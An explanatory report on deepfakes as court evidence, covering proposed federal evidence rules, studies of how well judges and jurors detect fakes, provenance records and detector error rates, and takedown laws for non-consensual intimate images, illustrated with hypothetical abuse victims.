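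The survey could only count challenges that somebody raised. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The material led to an indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. Nobody has established whether the material was made with AI, and the committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most cases of domestic and sexual abuse.

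The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October 2026. Capra had calculated that a rule approved for public comment that spring could take effect no earlier than 1 December 2028, so a year's delay means late 2029 at best. Even that may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

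People often confuse proposed Rule 707 with the deepfake rule, but it concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's conclusion about whether two paintings are by the same artist. The current text applies when a party offers such output without an expert and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party must show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable use of those methods in the case. Doing so "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert", though a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

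The public could comment on an earlier version of proposed Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee then rewrote it, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

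The rule could affect Tomas if the foreman offered a printout from detection software that rated the clip 86 percent likely to be fake. That looks like an expert opinion from a machine, so the foreman would normally need an expert to explain it. But Tomas would also need an expert if he responded with a printout of his own.

### Should the judge decide alone?

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges instead of juries to decide whether a recording is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she says studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, so they may believe a forgery. She has also argued since 2023 that lawyers will exploit jurors' doubts about recordings to get genuine ones rejected. A judge's ruling would protect the parties from both errors, provided that the judge gets it right. Delfino says the committee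 dismissed the idea "out of hand".

Delfino's proposal would appeal to Tomas because he would have to prove only once, to one judge, that the clip is real, and the foreman's lawyer could not spend the trial hinting that it was made with AI. But Tomas would also have only one chance, so the plan would work badly for a complainant who was assigned one of the judges who Epstein and Goodman think misread survivors.

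Judges may be no better than jurors at spotting fakes, though Capra expects them to be because they see many cases. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance, and the difference was statistically significant. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. Participants with legal training did no better than the others, and people were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

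The finding about genuine video is bad news for Tomas, and it conflicts with some older experiments in which people judged real videos more accurately than fakes. It also differs from the view in *AI evidence in jury trials* (Runyon, 2025) that jurors tend to treat AI output as authentic. Both views could be true of different media, or people may have grown more suspicious of video as fakes improved. Twenty-eight items are too few to settle the question, because the choice of clips can affect accuracy.

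The study is strong evidence that a judge should not decide just by watching the clip. But a judge can order an inspection of the phone, question Tomas and the foreman, and compare the clip with the workshop. A judge who does this may well decide more accurately than a juror, who must take the evidence as the lawyers present it.

In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whose confession a judge had ruled voluntary could still tell the jury how the police obtained it, because jurors need to know that to decide whether to believe the confession. The same reasoning probably protects a defendant who wants to tell the jury why a recording looks forged. According to Brinsa, Capra's current draft also lets the challenger keep disputing an item before the jury after the judge has admitted it.

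### The case for leaving the rules alone

In an essay reproduced in the committee's papers, the law professor Edward Cheng argues that the present rules are adequate. If anyone can make a passable forgery, he argues, jurors will learn to trust recordings less, and a recording's credibility will have to come from the person who presents it. He adds that juries also misjudge eyewitnesses and liars, and that the law usually addresses this with cross-examination and expert evidence rather than a special rule. Diamantis and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, arguing that courts have always had to deal with lies. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts have the tools they need, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so.

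Capra objects that jurors would be fooled for a long time before their expectations adjusted. He also points out that a general discount treats genuine and fake videos alike, when the point of a trial is to tell them apart. The second argument is stronger from a victim's point of view, because in Cheng's future, as in the one Rini fears, Tomas's clip would carry only about as much weight as his word.

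Recent cases give some support to each side, since the judges in *Amyda* and *Matter of M.S.* reached opposite results without any special rule. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal settlement case, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra thinks such an identification is too little proof now that software can imitate a voice. If the call was genuine, the existing rules produced the right result at little expense, but they would also have let in a good clone.

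### The argument that images were computer-made

American courts have faced a very similar defence. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 law banning sexual images that appeared to show children, even if no real child was involved. The government had argued that without the ban, defendants with images of real children would say a computer had made them, and experts might be unable to prove otherwise. The majority answered that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. It also saw serious constitutional difficulty in making defendants prove their images were lawful, since a person who did not make an image may have no way to find out who is in it. Leila has the same difficulty with her fake picture.

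Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. For most of the charges the Act creates, a defendant can escape conviction by proving that no actual child was used to make the images. Before trial, he must give notice and disclose the substance of any expert evidence. The Act therefore makes the accused carry the burden of persuasion on a point that could decide his guilt. This goes much further than draft Rule 901(c), which would only require him to produce evidence before a judge looked into an exhibit and would still leave the prosecution to prove every part of its case.

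Prosecutors can also charge people under an older law that requires a real child, but they must still prove that the child is real. Appeal courts have mostly refused to make that burden heavier. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors do not always need an expert to say that the child is real, because jurors can judge from the images. More recently, another held in *United States v. Schram* that "the government need not produce evidence to negate a speculative assertion" that a child is virtual (quoted in Judge Singas's dissent in *Matter of M.S.*).

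Nobody seems to have counted how often the defence worked. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in 2002 that the government had not pointed to a single acquittal. A year later Congress found that defendants were raising the argument in nearly every case, that some had succeeded, and that prosecutions had become much more expensive. The defence failed repeatedly in the published appeals, but those leave out acquittals. Its success rate was probably low, and the greater harm may have been the extra work for investigators and the cases that prosecutors never brought.

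Some of that work became a public service in 2002, when the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children set up a programme that helps prosecutors show that an image depicts a child whom police have already identified. Victims don't have to pay for that proof or come to court to repeat it in every case. Nothing comparable exists for Tomas, whose clip nobody has seen before. The courts' confidence in jurors is also harder to defend now than in 2003, when convincing computer-made images were rare.

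### What a defence lawyer may say

Even if a judge admits a recording, the accused can still benefit from general talk about AI fakes. The committee's draft note says judges can already stop this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court threw out a judgment for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

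Judges use these powers unevenly. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 wiretap case, the judge refused to let the defendant inspect the recording equipment but let him argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated. Capra disliked this because it lets the jury hear a suspicion with no evidence behind it. The ruling also disadvantaged the defendant, who had to argue without access to equipment that might have supported his claim.

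A fair limit would separate claims about AI in general from claims about the evidence in the case. Telling jurors that "software can fake anything" gives them no information about Tomas's clip. But a defendant must be free to say that the police never examined the phone, because the prosecution has to prove its case and a gap in the investigation can raise a reasonable doubt. The accused also needs the original file, or a chance to have someone inspect it, before a court can fairly demand evidence of forgery from him. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned the committee that someone could alter surveillance footage to put an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

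*The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) proposes new jury instructions to stop parties from benefiting by falsely claiming that evidence was made with AI. The wording would need testing, because Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning made a genuine confession less persuasive. An instruction that opens with the dangers of AI might therefore help the party making the false claim. A safer instruction would tell jurors that the existence of AI software is not evidence that anyone used it in this case, and that they should decide from the evidence about this recording. A judge would have little reason to give that instruction unless somebody had raised the possibility of AI fabrication.

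### Who pays for the proof

A baseless challenge can still be expensive to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who sued over a fight with casino security claimed that someone had inserted fake speech into the footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The casino company submitted a forensic analyst's report, the police submitted a sworn statement, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. A casino can afford an analyst, but Tomas would have none to answer a similar claim about a jolt in his clip, even though the jolt might only mean that the phone had slipped.

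Courts are short of resources to identify fakes too. The judge in *Mendones* suspected that other exhibits were also fake but said the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to find out.

In a criminal trial the prosecution pays to authenticate a recording, and federal law pays for experts for defendants who can't afford them. Civil cases are harder. Federal Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert and decide how the parties share the cost. A judge could let the foreman have the clip examined if he pays first, and he would recover the money if the expert finds a forgery. But an innocent foreman with no savings would then have the same problem as Tomas, so the judge would have to consider what each can afford.

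The best proof may also require the victim to give up her privacy. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article the committee reproduced, says that when authenticity is seriously disputed, only an examination of the original device consistently gives a reliable answer. The examiner can see whether the video is stored among the phone's other files as a real one would be. But a phone also holds the owner's messages, photographs and location history, and a woman leaving a violent partner has good reason to keep these from his lawyer. A neutral expert who reported only on the disputed file would reduce the risk. Courts should set these limits before asking anyone to hand over a phone.

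### Lawyers' duties and advice to judges

Some places have acted without waiting for the federal committee. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This should stop some forgeries while placing little burden on a client whose lawyer can check the phone that holds the recording. It could also make a cautious lawyer reluctant to use a genuine recording with gaps in its history. The duty applies only to lawyers offering evidence, so it doesn't cover lawyers who call a genuine recording fake or people who represent themselves.

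The Canadian Judicial Council issued guidance on AI and deepfake evidence in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidance is not binding and tells judges not to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it. It cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario judge accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

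The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder has called for specialised training for judges and better systems for storing and retrieving video evidence. Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence* also reports a concern that AI tools for cleaning up footage will widen inequality if only some parties can afford them. Delfino persuaded the committee to limit its draft to generative AI, partly because a broader rule might treat a security video as suspect merely because someone had sharpened it. The narrower draft would protect Tomas if he brightened his dark clip, as long as the app did not generate new detail.

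The advice most likely to reach Nadia's judge is a short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. It suggests asking the person who offers a suspect recording where it came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it, and what other evidence supports it. Someone without a lawyer can answer these questions without paying anyone. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the federal survey that most federal judges would reject a deepfake objection made without evidence, but nobody has surveyed the state judges who hear requests for protection orders.

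Some judges may worry more about forged recordings than about people who falsely call real ones fake. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he said. The British mother's fake audio showed that the danger is real, but a judge who has that danger in mind will start out doubting Nadia's voicemail.

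All of the guide's questions are for the person with the recording. A judge could also ask Nadia's former boyfriend whether he called her that evening, what he said if he did, and whether he will show the call list on his phone. If he denies calling and the phone company's records show a call of the same length at the same minute, his denial hurts his case.

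## Do detection tools and records of origin help genuine victims?

Detection tools and records of origin help some victims, but most people who report abuse can't rely on them yet. If Tomas's phone had attached a provenance record to his clip, showing which device made the file and how it was later edited, he would have a strong answer to the foreman. Few victims have such a record. Detection software doesn't need one, because it examines only the picture or sound to estimate whether AI made the file, but it wrongly flags some genuine recordings and misses many fakes. Neither helps Nadia show that a vanished picture existed.

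### How a provenance record works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Going by C2PA's own explainer, a phone that supported the standard would have handled Tomas's clip like this:

1. When Tomas stops filming, the phone calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key.
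2. If Tomas brightens the clip in an app that supports the standard, the app adds its own signed record of the edit, which also shows whether AI made it. The phone's record stays with the file.
3. When the firm's owner opens the clip in a compatible program, the program recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. It also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

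If the checks succeed, the clip has not changed since the last signature. A valid signature from the phone's camera would also rebut the foreman's claim that an app made the clip, unless somebody had broken into the phone and misused its key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so a record is only as trustworthy as the company or device that signed it.

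A valid record of origin does not prove that the foreman hit Tomas. Tomas could have staged the scene with a friend in the foreman's jacket, or pointed the phone at a screen playing an AI video. The core standard does not identify the people in a recording or the person who filmed it. According to C2PA's explainer, a record alone cannot show whether the content is true.

Records of origin can also have gaps. If someone crops a clip in an app that doesn't follow the standard for these records, the record may not show the crop. C2PA (2025) says in a white paper that people can still trust such a file if they trust whoever signs it next. A lawyer could therefore sign a victim's clip on the day the victim hands it over. That would protect the victim from a later claim that someone altered the clip in the lawyer's files, but it would not show what happened to the clip before then.

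### What one false alarm in twenty means

A detector scores each file, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which a file counts as fake. A genuine recording that scores above the cut-off is a false alarm, and a fake that scores below it is a miss. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through, so a company can make one figure look good by making the other worse.

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and catches 90 percent of fakes. If 1,000 people submit genuine recordings, the detector will flag 50 of them as fake. If another 20 people submit forgeries, it will flag 18 of those. Of the 68 flagged recordings, 50 will be genuine, or nearly three in four. An employer who treated every flag as proof of forgery would mostly be punishing people who had submitted genuine recordings.

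A flag does a lot of damage even when the employer reasons carefully, because this detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip. An employer who was 95 percent sure that Tomas's clip was genuine should be only 51 percent sure after a flag, and one who was 30 percent sure should drop to 2 percent. The other 950 people benefit, since a clean result should raise the doubting employer's confidence from 30 percent to 80 percent.

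The 50 people who receive false alarms may need an expert to refute them. Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* reports that most funding arrangements for poorer litigants cover legal representation but not forensic testing.

An accused person can also try several detectors and show only the result he likes. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine clips as fake, and made their mistakes independently, about 23 percent of genuine clips would be flagged by at least one. Real detectors share weaknesses, so the figure would probably be lower, but whoever judges the evidence should still ask how many detectors he tried.

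### How detectors do on real material

Accuracy figures can hide false alarms. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial detection tools on political images and videos that had circulated on social media, including genuine ones that people had accused of being fake. In September 2025, nine tools scored between 49 and 94 percent on the images, and three scored between 45 and 77 percent on the videos. Because most of the videos were fake, a program that called everything fake would have scored 82 percent, higher than all three video tools, while wrongly flagging every genuine video. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 percent, yet four of the image tools scored below 65 percent.

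*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors and general AI models in July 2026 on 79 deliberately difficult fake images and 21 genuine ones. The table gives both kinds of error for some of the tools: fakes passed as genuine and genuine images flagged as fake. The counts for the 2025 test are calculated from its published percentages. Those percentages add up only if "false acceptance rate" means fakes passed as genuine, although the paper's text sometimes uses the term for the reverse.

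| Tool | Test | Genuine items called fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | Images, Lin and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 24 of 200 |
| AI or Not | Videos, Lin and colleagues | 19 of 32 | 24 of 141 |
| Hive | Videos, Lin and colleagues | 3 of 32 | 93 of 141 |
| Hive | Images, Deshmukh and colleagues | 0 of 21 | 55 of 79 |
| Reality Defender | Images, Deshmukh and colleagues | 2 of 21 | 13 of 79 |
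| Neural Defend | Images, Deshmukh and colleagues | 3 of 21 | 1 of 78 |
| GLM-5.2, a general AI model | Images, Deshmukh and colleagues | 21 of 21 | 8 of 79 |

In the 2025 test, AI or Not wrongly flagged one genuine image but more than half of the genuine videos, so Tomas could have learned very little from its record on images about its reliability on video. GLM-5.2, a general AI model, classified every genuine image as fake, so someone who asks such a model whether a victim's photograph is real may get a useless answer.

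These samples are small. A tool that made no mistakes on 21 genuine images could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 13 percent. Neither test used recordings of abuse. Accuracy is also modest on larger collections. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that, on images that circulated in 2024, the leading commercial detector reached 82 percent accuracy and the three open-source detectors in the original test reached 61 to 69 percent. Castaneda and colleagues raised an open-source method's accuracy to 81 percent by adjusting its settings.

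The more dangerous error for Leila is a missed fake, because the head may take a clean result as proof that the picture is real. In the 2026 test, Hive missed 70 percent of the fakes and cleared every genuine image, so a clean result was only about 1.4 times as likely for a genuine image as for a fake. If the head thought there was a 5 percent chance that Leila had posed, a clean result should raise that only to about 7 percent. A flag from Hive would help her much more, since it flagged no genuine images. A tool that rarely raises false alarms would also be acceptable for Tomas, but its clean result would help him little.

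Leila's picture may be unusually hard to identify as fake. Deshmukh and colleagues describe AI edits of genuine photographs as the hardest fakes to detect in their collection, because most of the picture is real. An app that undresses the person in a holiday photograph may leave the face and the beach untouched.

### Why ordinary phone files cause trouble

Most victims film on ordinary phones, and detectors can mistake genuine phone pictures for AI images. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve academic detectors on genuine smartphone photographs (9,115 for all but one slow detector). With cut-offs suited to AI images from around 2019, several detectors wrongly flagged 11 percent or fewer. After the researchers reset the cut-offs using modern AI images, the twelve wrongly flagged between 17 and 91 percent, with one rising from 0.2 percent to 39 percent.

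Some of the errors may occur because newer phones use AI to sharpen and combine pictures, which could make a genuine photograph resemble a generated one. This can't explain most of the errors, because most of these photographs came from phones made before such processing was common. The detectors might do better or worse on photographs from the newest phones. They were also free research tools, and a good commercial detector may make far fewer mistakes.

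Compression also causes errors, because messaging apps and websites shrink files and remove some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a combination of five detectors that made 106 mistakes on 2,000 images, 66 of them false alarms. The images it got wrong were noticeably more compressed than the rest. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), a common form of compression moved genuine images' scores towards "generated" while hardly changing those of AI images. A correction removed most of that shift but also made compressed AI images look more genuine, so it protected people like Tomas but left people like Leila somewhat less protected.

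A victim who has only a forwarded copy may therefore be more likely to get a false alarm than if she still had the original file. Running the copy through the detector again would not help, because the cause of the error is still in the file.

### When a missing record looks suspicious

Pfefferkorn's reverse CSI effect, in which jurors discount a video that lacks technical proof, began as a worry about authentication tools. Pfefferkorn (2020), in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, imagines a police-brutality case in which a bystander films the officers on a cheap phone. The officers' cameras attach proof of authenticity to their footage, which is blurred and seems to cast doubt on the victim's account. The phone video is clear and supports him, but it has no such proof, and the officers' lawyer calls it a deepfake. The victim can't afford an expert and his lawyer expects the other side to discredit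 the bystander, so they withdraw the video.

She noted that most authentication tools were free, which made them easier to adopt. But as more people used them, lawyers would have more reason to question a video made without one.

Cost is also a concern. In a 2026 talk summarised by Starling Lab, Pfefferkorn mentioned $9,000 cameras that support C2PA and warned that the technology could worsen "existing disparities in who gets believed". A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had written that compatible cameras were so expensive that mostly professionals probably used them. Price should matter less as more phones adopt the standard, but there would then be a disparity between people with newer phones and people with older ones.

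WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, raised many of these problems in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), before C2PA existed. The paper discusses who authentication tools might exclude and what would happen if their ticks "work too well". Its fourteen dilemmas cover people with older hardware, people whose modified phones cannot produce a verifiable recording, and how anyone could appeal against a result. WITNESS also expected the tools to both help and hinder access to justice.

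A victim may have no record for reasons that have nothing to do with forgery:

- Her phone is too old to make one, or she filmed with an app that does not support the standard.
- She has only a screenshot, which leaves the record behind, or a copy that a friend forwarded through an app that strips it.
- The abuser controls the device. He may have bought the phone, know the passcode and have deleted the original, or he may have filmed the abuse himself, as someone did in the Iowa case.
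- She removed the record on purpose, because it could show where she was when she made the recording.

The more genuine recordings carry records of origin, the more a missing record should count against a clip. Suppose forgers never obtain a record, and the owner is 80 percent sure that Tomas's clip is genuine before he finds that it has none. If 2 percent of genuine clips carry records, he should remain about 80 percent sure. If half do, he should drop to 67 percent, and if 90 percent do, to 29 percent. Even an unprejudiced listener would therefore doubt files without records more as the standard spread.

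But those figures apply only when the owner knows nothing else about the person. If Tomas's phone can't make records, his clip would lack one whether it was genuine or forged, so the owner should stay at 80 percent. A forger could also claim to have an old phone, so the owner should ask to see it.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly viewers would react to a missing record. There is a little evidence that people judge amateur footage on other grounds. The Swansea researchers wrote in an article for the Academy of Social Sciences that participants who assessed a genuine clip from the war in Syria considered background voices, the presence of a witness and video quality, and did not start from disbelief. The researchers nevertheless recommended promoting C2PA and preserving the data attached to files.

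### How AI labels changed what people believed

Unlike a record of origin, which is evidence that an image is genuine, a label marks an image as AI-made. Where platforms label AI images, people may assume that unlabelled ones are real, which could help Tomas and hurt Leila.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this in April 2025 with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had photographs and half had AI images, and half of the claims made with each type of image were false. One group of participants saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and a third saw posts where some AI images had no label and some genuine photographs were labelled as AI.

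| Image | Claim | Effect of introducing labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | People believed the claim less |
| AI-made | True | People believed the claim less |
| Genuine photograph | False | People believed the claim more |
| Genuine photograph | True | No reliable change |

Labels modestly raised the chance that a participant correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image, from 82.1 percent to 84.9 percent. But overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, apparently because they treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

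A missing label is the greatest risk for Leila. Participants who saw some AI images without labels believed more of the false claims paired with AI images than participants who saw correct labels. The result is mildly reassuring for Tomas, because labels on other people's images did not make participants doubt true claims paired with unlabelled photographs. Wrongly labelling some genuine photographs as AI-made had no reliable effect either, but each participant saw only two such photographs with true claims, too few to show that the mistake is harmless. The posts were also news items, not accusations against someone the participant knew.

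Only 17 percent of participants thought that wrongly labelling a genuine image as AI-generated was worse than leaving an AI image unlabelled, while 34 percent thought the reverse and 48 percent considered the two equally bad. Most might have taken the mislabelling of genuine images more seriously if it had happened to them.

Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin received a label. The platforms had labelled 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in certain high-risk areas. LeeYouk and a colleague also tested more detailed labels, in which creators explained how and why they had used AI. The test involved 15 creators and 15 viewers, and used images connected with the conflict between the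 United States and Iran. Viewers found the explanations useful but did not consistently trust what the images showed. The study did not repeat the 2025 experiment and is too small to show whether explanations would prevent the side effects found there.

### The supporters' reply, and better designs

In C2PA's explainer, the answer to whether people should distrust media without a record begins "Maybe." The explainer then says that the standard is optional and that C2PA does not intend to create a "two-tier media ecosystem". Any company can use the specification without paying royalties, and supporters can reasonably expect costs to fall. For stripped records, their solution is to hide a watermark in the file or keep a digital fingerprint of it, so that a program can find the record again online.

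These replies are reasonable but incomplete. A recoverable record would help a woman who has only a forwarded copy if her phone made a record in the first place and the watermark or fingerprint survives the copying. But C2PA's intentions won't stop an employer from drawing his own conclusions from a missing record. The explainer itself says a record should improve the chances that a court will admit footage of police violence, and people will notice a missing record more as records become more helpful to those who have them.

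The wording on the screen could reduce the harm. When a program finds no record, it could display a note explaining that most devices do not make one, that copying often removes it, and that its absence does not show the file is fake. The note would have to change as records spread, because a missing record would eventually mean something for files from new phones. It would remain useful to ask whether the device would have made a record and whether the route the file took would have preserved it. A warning triangle would be a poor choice even now, since a general warning can weaken belief in genuine video.

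Detectors also need plainer results. LeeYouk proposes showing a detector's measured accuracy, its error rates and the conditions in which it fails. For a victim, the most useful figure is the false-alarm rate on files like hers, such as dark, forwarded phone videos. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on degraded real photographs for every method it tests, because a false accusation can harm a real person. A detector that has not been tested this way could return no verdict on a badly compressed clip, which would be better for Tomas than a confident but wrong one.

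Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend teaching people what labels mean and letting them appeal wrong ones. They also suggest certifying genuine content, as YouTube does when a valid record of origin shows that a camera captured a video. Certification would help victims whose phones create these records, but it would also make everyone else's recordings seem less reliable, so it should come with the explanation about missing records.

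Privacy has to be part of the design too. A newer report from WITNESS describes how systems that verify the origin of files could expose people's identities and help others watch them. A woman who has moved to a refuge can't safely send her former partner's lawyer a clip that reveals the refuge's address. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation that uses compatible software to remove a witness's identifying details and keeps a record that others can check. A victim at home would need to be able to do the same on her own phone, without an organisation's help.

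## What can police, schools and online platforms do?

Under recent laws in Britain and the United States, a platform can take down a sexual picture shared without consent, and the police can look for the person who shared it, without first determining whether the picture is real. These laws help Leila most, but they do nothing for Tomas, whose clip shows a beating, and little for Nadia, who can't point to a picture. Tomas and Nadia depend more on how much proof an employer, a school or a police officer requires before taking each step, since the most useful early steps need much less proof than a punishment does.

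### Laws that cover real and fake pictures

In England and Wales, section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, if that person did not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they did. 5KBW, a barristers' chambers, explains that the words "appear to show" cover deepfakes and make the offence broader than the previous one. The College of Policing uses similar wording in its guidance to officers.

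If prosecutors charged Leila's former colleague under this section, they would have to prove that he sent the picture, but not that it was fake. He would gain nothing by saying that she had posed for it. A man who shared a genuine picture of his former girlfriend would gain nothing by calling it AI-made. He could still claim that somebody had forged the messages that show him sending it, so some of the liar's dividend would remain.

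The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) takes a similar approach to removing images. It covers both authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are realistic intimate images made or altered with AI or other software. Victims can use the same procedure to ask a platform to remove either kind.

The criminal part of the Act does treat publishing a genuine image of an adult and publishing a forged one as separate offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Threatening to publish a genuine image also carries a maximum of two years, but the maximum for threatening to publish a forgery is 18 months. A woman whose former partner writes "I've got pictures of you" may not know whether the pictures are genuine or forged, or whether he has any, so prosecutors may have to find out before they can choose the charge.

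A forgery also counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. A platform might therefore refuse to remove a fake that Leila describes as obvious. Pointing out a sixth finger might weaken her claim, but her holiday photograph would not, because the test concerns how the image looks.

### What a removal notice must contain

The Act requires the person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, to send the platform a written notice with:

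- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information to identify and find the image;
- a brief statement that they believe in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to judge this;
- contact details.

A valid removal request does not need to include a police report, the original photograph or a statement about whether the image is real. Once the platform receives the request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

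The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, it told companies that the Act also protects people without an account on the platform and that victims do not have to report each duplicate. It also asked platforms to number each request and to tell people when they removed an image or why they did not. A platform that breaks the rules could pay $53,088 per violation.

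Platforms still have to decide what to do when the person who posted an image says the woman in it consented. *Unpacking The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Compliance Ambiguities* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, notes that the Act gives little guidance on how to handle such disputes or what evidence to assess. A cautious company will probably remove the image, since the Act protects it from liability for good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful.

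### What has happened since May 2026

An experiment from before the duty began shows why victims wanted a law. Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported them while posing as the people shown. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* that X removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringements within 25 hours. In three weeks, it removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity. With only 25 reports, the true removal rate under that policy could have been as high as 11 percent, which is still far below the rate for the copyright reports.

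Copyright, however, is a poor substitute for a law about consent. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so Leila might have a claim if her colleague altered a selfie but not if he altered a picture a friend took of her.

The duty took effect on 19 May 2026. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms that week. It found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky did not seem to accept reports from people without an account. The check did not cover what happened after victims filed a report.

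Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has begun, mostly against people and sites that are easy to condemn. According to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), the Justice Department had announced its first conviction under the Act by mid-June, and the government had seized two web domains that published forged intimate images. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose reports had gone unanswered for 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far.

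Nobody outside the platforms knows how many requests they have received or what share they granted. Riana Pfefferkorn, in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, asked companies to publish these figures, along with the average time to removal and the number of images they later restored. The Act doesn't require them to. Until some of them do, the only known benefit to victims is that they now have a legal deadline to point to.

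Britain passed a similar duty in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, but Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes the 48-hour rule as still to come. The minister Hanson (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the rule would also apply to search services and that the regulator Ofcom would enforce it. Companies could face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, according to UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026), and the government wants a single report from a victim to be enough for every platform to remove an image.

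That last aim addresses a burden that the American law mostly leaves in place. Li points out that survivors still have to search for their own images, document them, report them and start again when the images reappear on another site. Pfefferkorn adds that AI can quickly produce many different images of the same person, and each one requires another request.

### False notices and free speech

Critics of the American law worry that it makes removal too easy. Pfefferkorn objects that it has no penalty for bad-faith notices and requires no appeal for people whose posts are removed. Because platforms have a 48-hour deadline, face large fines for leaving an image up and have immunity for taking one down, she expects them to "remove first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use the law against sex workers' consensual material and against queer and trans people. *A Takedown of the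 Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the House of Representatives for passing the bill without any real markup, the stage at which a committee amends it.

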